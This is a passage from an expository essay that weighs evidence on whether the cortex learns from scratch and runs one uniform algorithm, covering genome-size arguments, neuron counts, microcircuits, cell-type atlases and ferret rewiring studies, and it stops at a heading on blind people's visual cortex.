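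Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice build the burrows typical of their own species even if mice of another species raise them. He thinks evolution should favour such innate abilities. Other things being equal, a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth would outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up.

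### A short code for a working network

Zador's group later tested whether a short code can produce a network that works before any training. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, started with a standard network for recognising handwritten digits, which has 636,010 adjustable numbers and is about 98% accurate after training. They gave each unit a binary label and built a second, much smaller network to act as the genome. From the labels of any two units, this small network calculates the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates the large network's weights.

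The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then used the small network to generate a new large one. They repeated this cycle 500 times. By the end, a "genome" of 1,973 numbers could generate a network that recognised 94% of digits before any further training. A genome of 613 numbers achieved 79%, where guessing would give 10%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome must have encoded a useful pattern of connections.

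The method also worked on harder tasks. When sorting colour photographs into ten categories, the network started at 76% accuracy with a genome 92 times smaller than itself, compared with 89% after full training. In a simple video game, the network played almost as well as a trained one from its first attempt, even when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller.

The experiments have clear limits. A 3,500-fold saving is far smaller than the 600,000-fold saving the human genome would need. The researchers also copied what each generation had learned back into its genome, which evolution can't do directly. The networks performed better at the start but didn't learn faster, and one that started out able to recognise digits was slightly slower than a random network at learning to recognise clothing.

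Even so, the results weaken the argument from the size of the genome. The genomes for the video game had up to about 10,000 numbers. If each number took 32 bits, 180 such genomes, one for each cortical area, would need about 58 million bits, or 1% of the human genome. A cortical area is far larger than a network that plays a video game, so this calculation is only weak evidence about what people actually inherit. But we can't rule out inherited skills in the cortex from the genome's size alone.

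The size of the genome does support the weaker conclusion that anything people inherit must be compact. The whole genome holds about 750 megabytes, and Byrnes's estimate from the number of genes supports the same conclusion. If the cortex inherits some of its contents, someone building brain-like AI would have a limited amount of information to recover, though recovering it might require working out how a growing brain unpacks it.

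Byrnes mainly objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. Many of Zador's examples don't involve the cortex, and spiders don't have one. Zador also mentions that mice react defensively to looming shapes, which is very close to the behaviour Byrnes attributes to the brainstem. These examples show that a genome can specify behaviour, but not that it does so in the cortex.

Some of Zador's other examples are more relevant. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and humans and other primates have a cortical area that specialises in faces. Byrnes could answer that the preference comes from the brainstem and that the cortical area develops because the infant then looks at a lot of faces. Zador also cites the hippocampus, where a map of space appears the first time young rats explore outside the nest. He describes the ability to form maps as innate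 and the maps as learned, and he and Byrnes barely disagree on this.

### What does the cortex do in newborns?

If Byrnes is right, the cortex shouldn't be responsible for anything useful a newborn does, except what it learned in the womb. *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023) gives him considerable support. It argues that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Psychologists often infer what newborns understand from where they look or how they turn their heads. Blumberg and Adolph doubt these inferences because parts of the brain beneath the cortex produce the movements.

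Liu, Raz and colleagues disagree with Blumberg and Adolph, who think the cortex has no influence on eye movements before three to six months. In *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults* (2023), they propose that it has a weak influence from the beginning, which then grows. Blumberg and Adolph reply in *Infant action and cognition* (2023) that the dispute is also about "core knowledge", that is, whether infants and adults share the same basic representations of things such as number. Even a weak influence at birth would be a problem for Byrnes if it helped the infant and didn't come from learning.

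Even if Blumberg and Adolph are right about movement, the cortex might contain inherited skills that can't affect behaviour until its outgoing connections mature. Teeth also appear months after birth, without being learned. The cortex might also perceive a good deal before it can move anything. *Neural decoding reveals specialized kinematic tuning after an abrupt cortical transition* (Glanz, Sokoloff and Blumberg, 2023) reports that even the motor cortex develops a representation of sensations from the limbs early in its long development. We would expect this if the cortex has to learn about the body before it can control it, but an inherited programme of growth could follow the same order.

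Byrnes warns that such evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns stick out their tongues to imitate adults or do it in response to anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a real behaviour may not be innate, because by three months an infant has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn it.

The same difficulty affects the newest brain scans. Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 130 infants at two months and 65 of them again at nine months, according to Scimex's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old*. The infants looked at pictures from 12 categories, such as birds and trees. At two months, activity patterns in the ventral visual cortex, which helps adults recognise objects, already resembled those of adults. The resemblance was stronger at nine months, as The Transmitter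 reports in *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*.

These results make it hard to believe that the visual cortex remains disorganised for many months. They don't show that its categories are innate, because at Byrnes's rate a two-month-old has been awake for well over two million seconds, in which it could have learned them. Nature Asia (2026) treats how much comes from experience and how much is present at birth as an open question. The scans also don't show that the infants use the categories for anything. Even a network with random weights responds differently to a bird and a tree, though we wouldn't expect its responses to match an adult's closely.

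### Practice before the eyes open

The neuroscientist who commented on Byrnes's essay had a more direct objection. Researchers have recorded from the visual cortex of animals whose eyelids they had sewn shut before the animals could see anything. Already, many of the neurons responded to edges at particular angles, inputs from the retina were in the right order, and inputs from the two eyes had separated. The commenter added that animals can more or less find their way around as soon as their eyes open.

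Byrnes asked whether this would still be true without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that spread across the retina before the eyes open, without any light. The cortex could learn about edges from these waves before it sees any. The commenter replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. In one strain of mice, the waves still occur but are less coordinated in space and time. These mice can't follow moving stripes with their eyes, and the neurons in their visual cortex respond abnormally.

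On balance, this exchange supports Byrnes's hypothesis. If the cortex merely needed some activity to grow, the badly coordinated waves might have been enough. The mice's problems suggest that the pattern of the waves matters, as it would if the cortex were learning from them. But this defence makes the hypothesis harder to test. If the cortex can learn from practice data that the genome arranges, then a skilled newborn cortex isn't evidence against the hypothesis. Critics would instead have to find useful circuits that form even when researchers block all patterned activity.

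### When does learning start?

The commenter also questioned whether it makes sense to talk about the brain's starting state. An engineer sets a network's weights at random before training begins, but in a brain, activity strengthens some connections, removes others and adds new ones while the brain is still growing. The commenter asked whether the starting point is when the first synapses form, when the animal is born, or after college graduation.

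Byrnes replied by asking whether a program that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might learn from scratch. The commenter thought it might, and doubted that whatever evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary.

They still disagreed about how much built-in knowledge learning needs. The commenter thought it was impractical to learn everything from scratch in the time available, and gave the example of convolutional networks, which are wired on the assumption that nearby pixels are related. These networks learn to recognise images much more easily than networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Byrnes pointed out that convolutional networks also learn from scratch, because their weights start out random and the built-in assumption is in the wiring. The commenter agreed but replied that built-in knowledge can move from the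 wiring or the learning rule into the weights almost immediately. In the extreme case, a learning rule could begin by setting every weight to its adult value.

A cortex with that rule would technically learn from scratch, but the claim would no longer mean much. Someone building brain-like AI would care how much evolved design they had to copy from the brain, wherever it was stored. The commenter expected the design to include "a ton" of genetic information. Byrnes accepts that the wiring plan and settings may be fairly complicated, but he thinks builders could take them from published neuroscience and would need only some of them for human-level intelligence.

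Byrnes says he is confident mostly because of how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain and behaviour. Other people can't easily check this, and explaining known facts is easier than predicting new ones. The commenter wanted him to specify an abstract learning system, demonstrate that it can do what a mind does, and then identify its parts in the brain. The commenter thought he was skipping the demonstration.

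## Is the cortex built the same way everywhere?

Mountcastle inferred from the similar look of the tissue across the cortex that every area does the same thing to different inputs. Since then, anatomists have counted the neurons in many areas, traced their connections and recorded which genes they use.

### How many neurons lie under each patch of surface?

In *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex* (1980), Rockel, Hiorns and Powell compared six areas of the cortex in mice, rats, cats, macaque monkeys and humans. They cut the tissue into slices 25 micrometres thick, at right angles to its surface. They then counted every neuron with a distinct nucleus in a strip 30 micrometres wide, running from the surface down to the white matter, the long fibres beneath the cortex.

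The human motor cortex is nearly three times as thick as a mouse's, but the strips held almost the same number of neurons. The averages ranged only from 102 to 115, except in the primary visual area (V1) of primates, which had 268 in macaques and 259 in humans. Outside V1, neurons were spaced further apart where the cortex was thicker. Rockel and his co-authors suggested that the whole neocortex is built from the same structural units, and that areas have different functions because their units connect to different places. They added, more tentatively, that the units might all process information in much the same way.

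Each strip covered 750 square micrometres of surface, so 110 neurons per strip is about 147,000 per square millimetre. But the tissue had shrunk during preparation. In the human brain that the researchers checked, lengths had shrunk by 18%, so each square millimetre of prepared tissue had been about 1.5 square millimetres when fresh. Correcting for this gives about 99,000 neurons per square millimetre of fresh tissue.

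Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators instead count neurons by grinding a piece of preserved brain into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, staining the nuclei and counting them in small samples. An antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons shows what proportion of the cells are neurons. This method can cover an entire cortex, but it destroys all information about the layers.

Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008) found in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex* that the number of neurons per square millimetre varied threefold across nine primate species and a tree shrew. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports a wider range, with averages of 10,752 for the elephant, 80,064 for humans and 122,998 for the squirrel monkey. A large brain therefore can't just be a small brain with more copies of an identical column. But these are averages over the whole cortex,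 so they don't show whether the areas of a single brain differ.

Collins, Airey and colleagues (2010), in *Neuron densities vary across and within cortical areas in primates*, measured neuron density in pieces of one hemisphere from each of five primates (two galagos, an owl monkey, a macaque and a baboon). Density varied up to fivefold within and between species and was highest in V1. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* describes much of this variation as a smooth gradient from the back of the brain to the front. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, saw the same trend in a chimpanzee, except in one prefrontal region with unusually many neurons.

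The two methods' results contradict each other most directly in the mouse. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, divided the mouse cortex into 18 areas and found that the number of neurons per square millimetre varied 4.5-fold, from about 25,000 in the orbital area, at the front, to 111,000 in the area for touch on the limbs. The table compares some of their results with the 1980 counts for areas with similar names.

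| Area of mouse cortex | Neurons per strip (1980) | Neurons per mm² (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 111 | 42,000 |
| Parietal | 105 | 60,000 |
| Motor | 109 | 67,000 |
| Touch (face, in the 2013 count) | 112 | 84,000 |
| Primary visual | 112 | 91,000 |

The newer figures also have weaknesses. The researchers took the size of each area from a standard atlas instead of measuring it in their four mice, and they multiplied their counts by 1.3 to 1.5 to correct for tissue lost in slicing. If slicing removed more from some areas than from others, the comparison would be inaccurate.

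Also in 2013, Carlo and Stevens repeated the 1980 study in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*. They used modern stereology, which samples tissue in three dimensions so that large and small cells are equally likely to be counted, and confirmed the original result. *The elephant brain in numbers* replies that such counts cover only small portions of the cortex in a few species. That could explain part of the disagreement, since a few well-chosen strips might miss variation that a count of the whole cortex would include.

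The differences between species are too large to dismiss. Within a brain, nobody disputes that primate V1 is exceptional, and the whole-cortex counts make it likely that other areas differ too, though it's less certain by how much. These differences are only weak evidence against a common algorithm, because the number of units in a layer is a typical hyperparameter, a setting that a programmer chooses before training. A programmer could widen a layer from 110 units to 268 by changing one number in the code. Equal counts wouldn't have proved that the algorithm was the same either.

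### The canonical microcircuit

The connections between neurons are better evidence. In *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex* (1989), Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed that the cortex might repeat one basic circuit everywhere. They sent brief electrical pulses along the fibres that enter the visual cortex of cats, and recorded from inside single neurons. The pulses briefly excited the neurons, then inhibited them for much longer. They could reproduce this response with a model of only three groups of cells: pyramidal cells in the upper layers, pyramidal cells in the lower layers, and inhibitory cells connected to both.

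In this circuit, the thalamus supplies only a small part of the excitation. Cortical cells amplify this input by exciting one another. Suppose each unit of activity produces *g* further units a moment later. One unit of input then produces 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*) units in total, which is five if *g* is 0.8. Inhibition keeps the activity from growing without limit.

Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, review a more detailed version, based mainly on the touch, visual, auditory and motor areas of rodents. Signals typically take this route:

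1. Layer 4 receives fast sensory input from the thalamus. It excites layers 2 and 3 strongly, and gets little excitation back.
2. Cells in layers 2 and 3 combine this with input from other cortical areas. They send signals to other areas, to the opposite hemisphere and down to layer 5.
3. Large cells in layer 5 collect the results, along with some direct input from the thalamus, and send them out of the cortex to places such as the brainstem and spinal cord. They return little to the local circuit.
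4. A separate class of cells in layer 6 sends signals back to the thalamus. Their input comes mainly from higher cortical areas, most of them rarely fire, and their job is largely a mystery.

The inhibitory cells also fall into a few main classes, which connect to one another in a regular order. Harris and Shepherd conclude that the same classes, with broadly the same connections, occur in all the areas that researchers have studied closely. They compare cortical areas to hands and feet, which contain similar bones in a similar arrangement. The bones differ mostly in size and proportion, even though we use hands for grasping and feet for walking.

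This comparison supports the idea of a common plan, but it also shows how much variations on one plan can differ. An engineer who thoroughly understood the foot would have a good start on understanding the hand but would still have much to learn about grasping.

### Where the circuit varies

Layer 4 varies the most. In the cat's V1, a layer 4 cell responds to edges at a particular angle because it adds up signals from thalamic cells whose small patches of the visual field lie in a line. In tree shrews, layer 4 keeps two kinds of input in separate sublayers, and cells don't respond to particular angles until the next stage, in layers 2 and 3. In the touch and hearing areas of rodents, inhibition reaches a layer 4 cell slightly later than excitation, so the cell has only a brief window in which to fire.

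These look like different methods of processing input, and a builder might need to understand each of them. But Harris and Shepherd report that incoming fibres from the thalamus shape much of layer 4 during development, so a single set of growth rules could produce several of these arrangements. They also found little evidence of major differences in local wiring outside layer 4.

The motor cortex seems to have a rudimentary layer 4. Like some other areas, it can appear to lack the layer, since it has no distinct layer of granule cells, but genes typical of layer 4 are active there at the expected depth. In a program, having a rudimentary layer 4 might be like shrinking one layer of a network instead of deleting it.

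The neurons also differ. Excitatory synapses on a pyramidal cell are mostly on spines, tiny bumps along its dendrites. Guy Elston and his collaborators injected dye into thousands of pyramidal cells, mainly in monkeys, to make the spines visible. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, which summarises their work on layer 3, dendrites are smallest and have the fewest spines in V1, and they branch more and have more spines through the later visual areas. The difference is greater still at the front of the brain. Elston's *Cortex, cognition and the cell* (2003) reports that prefrontal pyramidal cells have up to 23 times as many spines as those in V1.

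In Hawkins and Ahmad's model, a cell uses about 20 synapses to recognise each pattern, so a cell with 23 times as many synapses could recognise 23 times as many patterns. Elston thinks extra connections between prefrontal cells could also help them stay active after an input has ended, which short-term memory seems to require.

The formula for amplification shows how this might happen without a new algorithm. With *g* at 0.8, activity falls to 11% of its starting level ten steps after the input stops. With *g* at 0.98, 82% remains, so the second circuit can hold information that the first would quickly lose. This is a toy calculation, not a measurement of either area, but it shows that changing one setting can change what a circuit does.

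When a mouse runs, neurons in the upper layers of its visual cortex respond more strongly to what it sees, while those in its auditory cortex respond less strongly to sounds. Yet the two areas appear to have the same inhibitory circuit, and running activates the same class of inhibitory cell, called Vip, in both.

Harris and Shepherd suggest that different connection strengths could explain this. Vip cells inhibit a second class, Sst cells, which inhibit the pyramidal cells. When Vip cells fire, they therefore reduce the inhibition of the pyramidal cells, which raises their activity by an amount *a*. But Sst cells also inhibit a third class, Pvalb cells, which inhibit the pyramidal cells too. When Sst cells are less active, Pvalb cells can fire more, which lowers pyramidal activity by *b*. If we ignore the circuit's other connections, the net effect is *a* − *b*, which may be positive in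 one area and negative in another.

So the same wiring diagram can produce opposite effects. This supports treating differences between areas as settings, but it also means that two areas with the same diagram may do different things. Researchers have checked the diagram in only a few places, and Harris and Shepherd say they don't know whether the finer subclasses of cell have the same connections everywhere. Studies of rodent touch and movement can't show how the human language areas work.

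### Do different areas have the same types of cell?

Researchers can now sort neurons by measuring which genes are active in each one. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues (2018) did this for 23,822 cells from two distant parts of the mouse cortex, V1 and a motor area near the front. They found 133 cell types. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron occurred in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one.

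The second result seems to count against uniformity, because excitatory cells make up at least 80% of cortical neurons. But two areas far apart can look distinct even if the cells between them change gradually. *A taxonomy of transcriptomic cell types across the isocortex and hippocampal formation* (Zizhen Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports that cells do vary gradually across the cortex, based on a sample of about 1.3 million cells from the whole mouse cortex. It also reports that the hippocampal region, which has a simpler layered structure, contains counterparts of all the main subclasses of excitatory cell in the six-layered cortex.

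The human evidence is similar. In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues studied eight areas chosen to cover the range of human cortical structure and found that the same 24 subclasses of cell made up all eight. But the proportions of excitatory cells varied substantially, and V1 again stood out, with many more layer 4 cells and some specialised inhibitory neurons of its own.

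To make a larger map of the mouse cortex, Xiaoyin Chen and colleagues recorded the activity of 104 genes in more than four million cortical neurons without removing them from the tissue (*Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, 2024). They could usually tell which area a piece of cortex came from by the proportions of its cell types.

These studies suggest that cortical areas share a common set of components in different proportions, as we would expect if evolution had adjusted one design. They are weaker evidence about algorithms, because the genes active in a neuron don't show which neighbours it connects to or what changes those connections.

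### The search for a repeated unit

The most detailed map of the connections themselves comes from the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. They then sliced and imaged about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

In one of the project's papers, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect than nearby neurons with different ones. This was true within layers, between layers and between areas. In another, *Inhibitory specificity from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues showed that many inhibitory cells connect to particular types of target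 rather than whatever is nearby. Marissa Weis and colleagues used the same tissue to compare the shapes of over 30,000 excitatory neurons in three areas. They found that the shapes mostly varied gradually and that the clearest differences between areas were in layer 4.

This agrees well with Harris and Shepherd, but the sample was especially likely to show uniformity. It came from one mouse and covers only V1 and neighbouring visual areas, which do related work on related input. A rule that holds there may fail in the motor or prefrontal cortex.

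The evidence is weaker for the column, which Mountcastle proposed as the repeated unit. In *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005), Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that columns may have no purpose. Their main example is the ocular dominance column, a band of cells in V1 that respond mostly to one eye. Macaques and humans have these bands, but many mammals that see well don't. Some squirrel monkeys have clear bands, while others have almost none. Horton and Adams found no visual ability that depended on the bands.

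They also point out that researchers use "column" for many different things, including any vertical group of cells that respond to the same feature. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* similarly says that recent work doesn't support a standard version of the much thinner minicolumn, with a fixed set of cells and connections.

A common algorithm could exist even if columns aren't real units, so Horton and Adams undermine only one way of finding it, which is to isolate a column and work out what it does. They recommend describing the circuits peculiar to each area, nearly the opposite of Hawkins's advice to start with what all areas share.

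Other researchers have looked for a repeated pattern of activity. In *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power across the primate cortex*, Diego Mendoza-Halliday, Alex Major and colleagues (2024) used electrodes to record from all the layers in 14 areas of macaque cortex. They reported that, in all these areas, fast electrical rhythms were strongest in the upper layers and slower rhythms in the lower layers. Recordings from marmosets and humans showed much the same pattern, but recordings from mice resembled it less.

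Charles Schroeder's group soon disputed this. In *Is there a ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power across primate neocortex?* (2024), Mackey and colleagues applied the same methods to their own recordings from V1 and auditory areas in monkeys. They found that the pattern didn't generalise well to any of these areas and was an unreliable guide to the position of layer 4. They also questioned how common the pattern was in the original data.

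These areas are a fair test because anatomists already agree on where their layers are. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the rhythm is poor evidence that the cortex is uniform. Even if the rhythm were universal, it might only reflect large cells being in similar positions in every area.

### A different setting or a different algorithm?

Byrnes accepts that cortical areas differ in their layers, cell shapes and connections. He treats these as differences in the hyperparameters, large-scale wiring or training signals of one learning algorithm. He claims that a researcher who thoroughly understood how one area works would be well on the way to understanding any other. The neuroscientist who commented on his essay was willing to treat layer thickness as a hyperparameter, and remarked that most computational neuroscientists ignore such differences without terrible consequences.

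Byrnes's most original argument concerns the parts of the cortex that don't have six layers. The hippocampus and some other old regions have about three, and anatomists call them allocortex. Intermediate types lie between the allocortex and the six-layered cortex. *The Structural Model* (2019) describes how layers become more numerous and more distinct along gradients leading away from the allocortex. One intermediate type, proisocortex, has a poorly developed layer 4.

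Byrnes argues that we wouldn't see such a gradation if the two ends ran unrelated algorithms. Nobody could change a program that sorts lists into one that searches for values to satisfy a logical formula by small steps and have a useful program at every stage. But an algorithm's settings can change gradually. His example is the ResNet, a network design in which each block adds a correction *F*(*x*) to the signal *x* passing through it, giving *x* + *F*(*x*). As an engineer removes units from a block, the correction gets simpler until it disappears, leaving just *x*. The network can still learn at every stage, though it may learn less well.

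The gradual change in tissue that anatomists see between the hippocampus and the visual cortex is a good reason to think the two have something in common. It is weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm, because nobody has measured a matching gradation in how the areas compute or learn. The tissue also changes abruptly in some places. At the edge of V1 in monkeys, the number of neurons in a strip drops from about 268 to 110.

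Some learning algorithms that look quite different can be connected by a continuous range of methods. Suppose a program is learning to predict how much reward will follow from each position in a game. It could correct its prediction after every move, using its own prediction for the next position (temporal-difference learning), or wait until the game ends and use the reward it actually received (Monte Carlo learning). A standard formula has a setting, λ, that gives the first method at λ = 0 and the second at λ = 1, and the values in between also give usable methods.

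We could call these two algorithms or two settings of one. For a builder, the label matters less than having one formula that covers both, because someone who understood the formula at λ = 0 would have little trouble with λ = 1. Byrnes's test of whether understanding one area helps with the next is therefore more useful than asking whether the areas are "really" the same.

Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean think an understanding of one cortical area would carry over to others much less easily. In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), they point out that decades of work on the canonical circuit had produced no agreement on what it computes, or even on whether it exists. They doubt that one uniform circuit could account for abilities as varied as vision, language and planning. They propose instead that different areas of the cortex combine different operations from a broad set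 of elementary ones, such as storing sequences, routing signals, holding items in working memory and attaching a value to a variable.

Some researchers compare the cortex to a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of a regular grid of similar blocks that an engineer can configure after manufacture. Two such chips look the same under a microscope even if one controls a motor and the other processes sound. Similar cortical tissue might likewise do different work. The comparison applies to nearly all the evidence from cell types and typical connections, because that evidence describes the blocks better than it describes their configuration.

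If learning configures the blocks, Byrnes can accept the comparison, because the areas would differ only in the way that transformers trained on different data differ. If genes configure them, a builder would have to discover the operations one by one. The small genome limits how many operations there could be, but a few dozen would fit easily.

Marcus and his co-authors are right that a common algorithm ought to explain specific abilities, and that nobody has shown how one would produce all of human thought. But they haven't identified a set of operations in the tissue and shown that different areas use different ones. Researchers' failure to agree on a canonical computation is also weak evidence that there are many, because they could equally disagree if there were a single computation that was hard to work out.

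### What would count against uniformity?

The claim that the cortex is uniform predicts nothing if its defenders can call every difference between areas a hyperparameter after the fact. An artificial network with enough hyperparameters can imitate almost any other, so defenders need to say in advance how many they will allow.

One way to do this is to compare the lengths of descriptions. Suppose researchers had a 1,000-line program that reproduced how V1 computes and learns. They would then try to adapt it to an area of the prefrontal cortex by changing as few lines as possible. If changing 30 lines were enough, Byrnes would be right in the sense that matters to someone building brain-like AI. If they had to write 900 new lines, he could not defend his claim by calling the differences "settings". These numbers are only examples, and nobody can write either program yet, but researchers can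 run smaller versions of the test now.

One possible test uses running mice. If the visual and auditory areas have the same inhibitory circuit with different connection strengths, researchers should be able to measure those strengths, put them into a single model and predict that running boosts responses in one area and weakens them in the other. If the model instead predicted the same effect in both areas, even after researchers allowed for their different inputs, that would be evidence against the idea that the circuits differ only in connection strengths.

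Comparing how synapses change in different areas would test uniformity more directly. The hypothesis would be less plausible if the same class of neuron, receiving the same pattern of activity and the same chemical signals, strengthened a synapse in one area and weakened it in another, and no gradual change in conditions could turn one response into the other. A difference in learning speed would be much weaker evidence against it, as would differences in the thickness of the cortex, the number of its neurons or the size of their dendrites, which the hypothesis already allows.

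Wiring maps could also provide evidence against a shared circuit. If one area had a major class of cell that other areas lacked, especially outside layer 4, or a strong connection that ran in the opposite direction, the difference would be hard to explain as a change in the circuit's settings. The MICrONS map covers only visual areas, but comparing it with a map of the same quality from a mouse's prefrontal cortex could show whether such differences exist.

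## Can one part of the cortex take over the work of another?

Researchers can test what a cortical area is able to learn by giving it signals it wouldn't normally receive. Cell counts and wiring diagrams don't show this. If all areas run one learning algorithm and learn their contents from experience, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes should learn to process vision, but if its method suits only sound, it should do this badly or not at all. Hawkins uses evidence of this kind to support uniformity, including that blind people use their visual cortex for other things.

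If one area fails to take over another's work, the failure is hard to interpret. The new signals might not reach the area in a usable form, its output might go to parts of the brain that can't use it, or the animal might be too old to learn much. A success is more informative, but only about the areas tested, since two areas could share an algorithm that others lack.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

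A newborn ferret is so immature that fibres from the thalamus haven't yet grown into the layers of its cortex. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT took advantage of this to send visual signals to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes the surgery. One day after birth, the researchers destroyed the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that normally receives fibres from the retina, and cut off the auditory part of the thalamus from its usual input. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers didn't touch the connections from there to the primary auditory area (A1), so A1 developed with visual signals arriving along its normal route.

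A1 usually contains a one-dimensional map of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that sorts sounds by frequency. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that rewired A1 contained a two-dimensional map of the retina instead.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur looked for a finer feature of V1, the primary visual area. Neighbouring neurons there prefer edges at similar angles, and the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface, except at points called pinwheels, where regions for all the angles meet like slices of a pie. They showed striped patterns to adult ferrets and photographed slight changes in the light that active cortex reflects, comparing A1 in four rewired ferrets with V1 in three normal ones. They also injected a tracer into the cortex of these and other ferrets to see which cells had long horizontal connections to the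 injected spot.

| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity for edge angle | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response |
| Pinwheels per mm² | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of cells connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of the patches | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

So the change in input altered both the responses of A1's neurons and the wiring between them. But A1's map was less orderly than V1's, and each region that preferred a single angle was larger. Sur told MIT News that the rewired networks "remain something different" from those in V1. The tissue itself may have limited the change, but the input also differed, because most of the retinal cells that supply rewired A1 belong to a different class from those that supply V1. We therefore can't tell how much of the disorder comes from the tissue.

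Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could use this pathway. They rewired one hemisphere and, as Bioprocess Online (2000) reported, rewarded the ferrets for going to one side in response to light and to the other in response to sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets went to the side for light. If activity in A1 always produced an experience of sound, they should have gone to the side for sound.

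*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces the scores of one of these ferrets. The ferret still detected the light after the researchers destroyed the visual thalamus on the rewired side, but it mostly failed after they also destroyed A1. Rewired ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, although they saw less detail than they would have with a normal visual pathway.

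Pallas's conclusion supports Hawkins's view. Georgia State University, in its account of her work, says the results show that circuits in different cortical areas are "actually very similar". It adds that the rewired cortex, in gaining its new ability, became worse at processing the sound that still reached it.

Other experiments have had similar results. Izraeli et al. (2002) removed the eyes of hamsters and found that sound then activated structures that normally handle vision. The ferret experiments remain the most detailed, but they have two important limits. A1 and V1 are both primary sensory areas, with similar input from the thalamus. The visual tasks were also simple, and none of them required the ferrets to use the map of angles.

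### Visual tissue in the touch cortex

In 1991, Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary replaced touch cortex in newborn rats with pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos. Touch cortex in rats contains barrels, which are clusters of cells in layer 4 that each correspond to one whisker. Visual cortex doesn't have them. Fibres from the touch part of the thalamus grew into the transplants, which then formed barrels.

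The barrels show that tissue from one sensory area can adopt the structure of another, but not that the rats could feel with that tissue or that it learned in the same way as ordinary touch cortex.

O'Leary had already argued that the cortex begins as a fairly uniform sheet, a protocortex, and that fibres from the thalamus largely determine which area forms where. Pasko Rakic had instead proposed in 1988 that the dividing cells that produce the cortex already contain a map of its future areas, a protomap, and pass this information on to the neurons they make.

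Later experiments gave Rakic considerable support. Mice that lack the gene *Gbx2* don't develop normal connections from the thalamus to the cortex. Researchers reported in 1999 that the genes that mark different regions of cortex were still active in the right places in these mice. The mice die at about the time of birth, so nobody could find out whether their cortical areas would have worked.

In 2001, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove shifted the position of cortical areas in mice by changing the supply of FGF8, a growth factor that the front edge of the embryonic cortex releases. When they increased the supply in embryos, the barrels formed further back, and when they blocked some of it, the barrels formed further forward. When they added a second source at the back, some mice grew part of a second set of barrels.

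A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the concentration of the growth factor at a distance *x* from the front is *c*₀e^(−*x*/*d*), where *c*₀ is the concentration at the source and *d* determines how quickly the concentration falls. If the touch area forms where the concentration reaches a threshold *c*\*, it will form at *x* = *d* ln(*c*₀/*c*\*). Doubling the concentration at the source moves the area back by *d* ln 2, or about 0.7*d*. The cells still respond to a given concentration in the same way, but the concentration that signals their position has changed. The real system uses several such signals.

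The two accounts are compatible if genes lay out a rough map and input then refines it. Xiaoyin Chen and colleagues' study mapping cell types across the mouse cortex supports this idea. When they removed the eyes of newborn mice, the mix of cell types in the visual areas became more like that of neighbouring areas.

A protomap would be a problem for uniformity only if it gave areas different algorithms. It could instead specify the wiring plan and settings that Byrnes already expects the genome to provide. Smooth gradients of a few growth factors seem well suited to adjusting such settings. But this isn't conclusive, because cells can also respond to a smooth gradient by switching on different genes on either side of a threshold. In fruit fly embryos, such gradients help divide the body into segments.

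### The visual cortex of blind people

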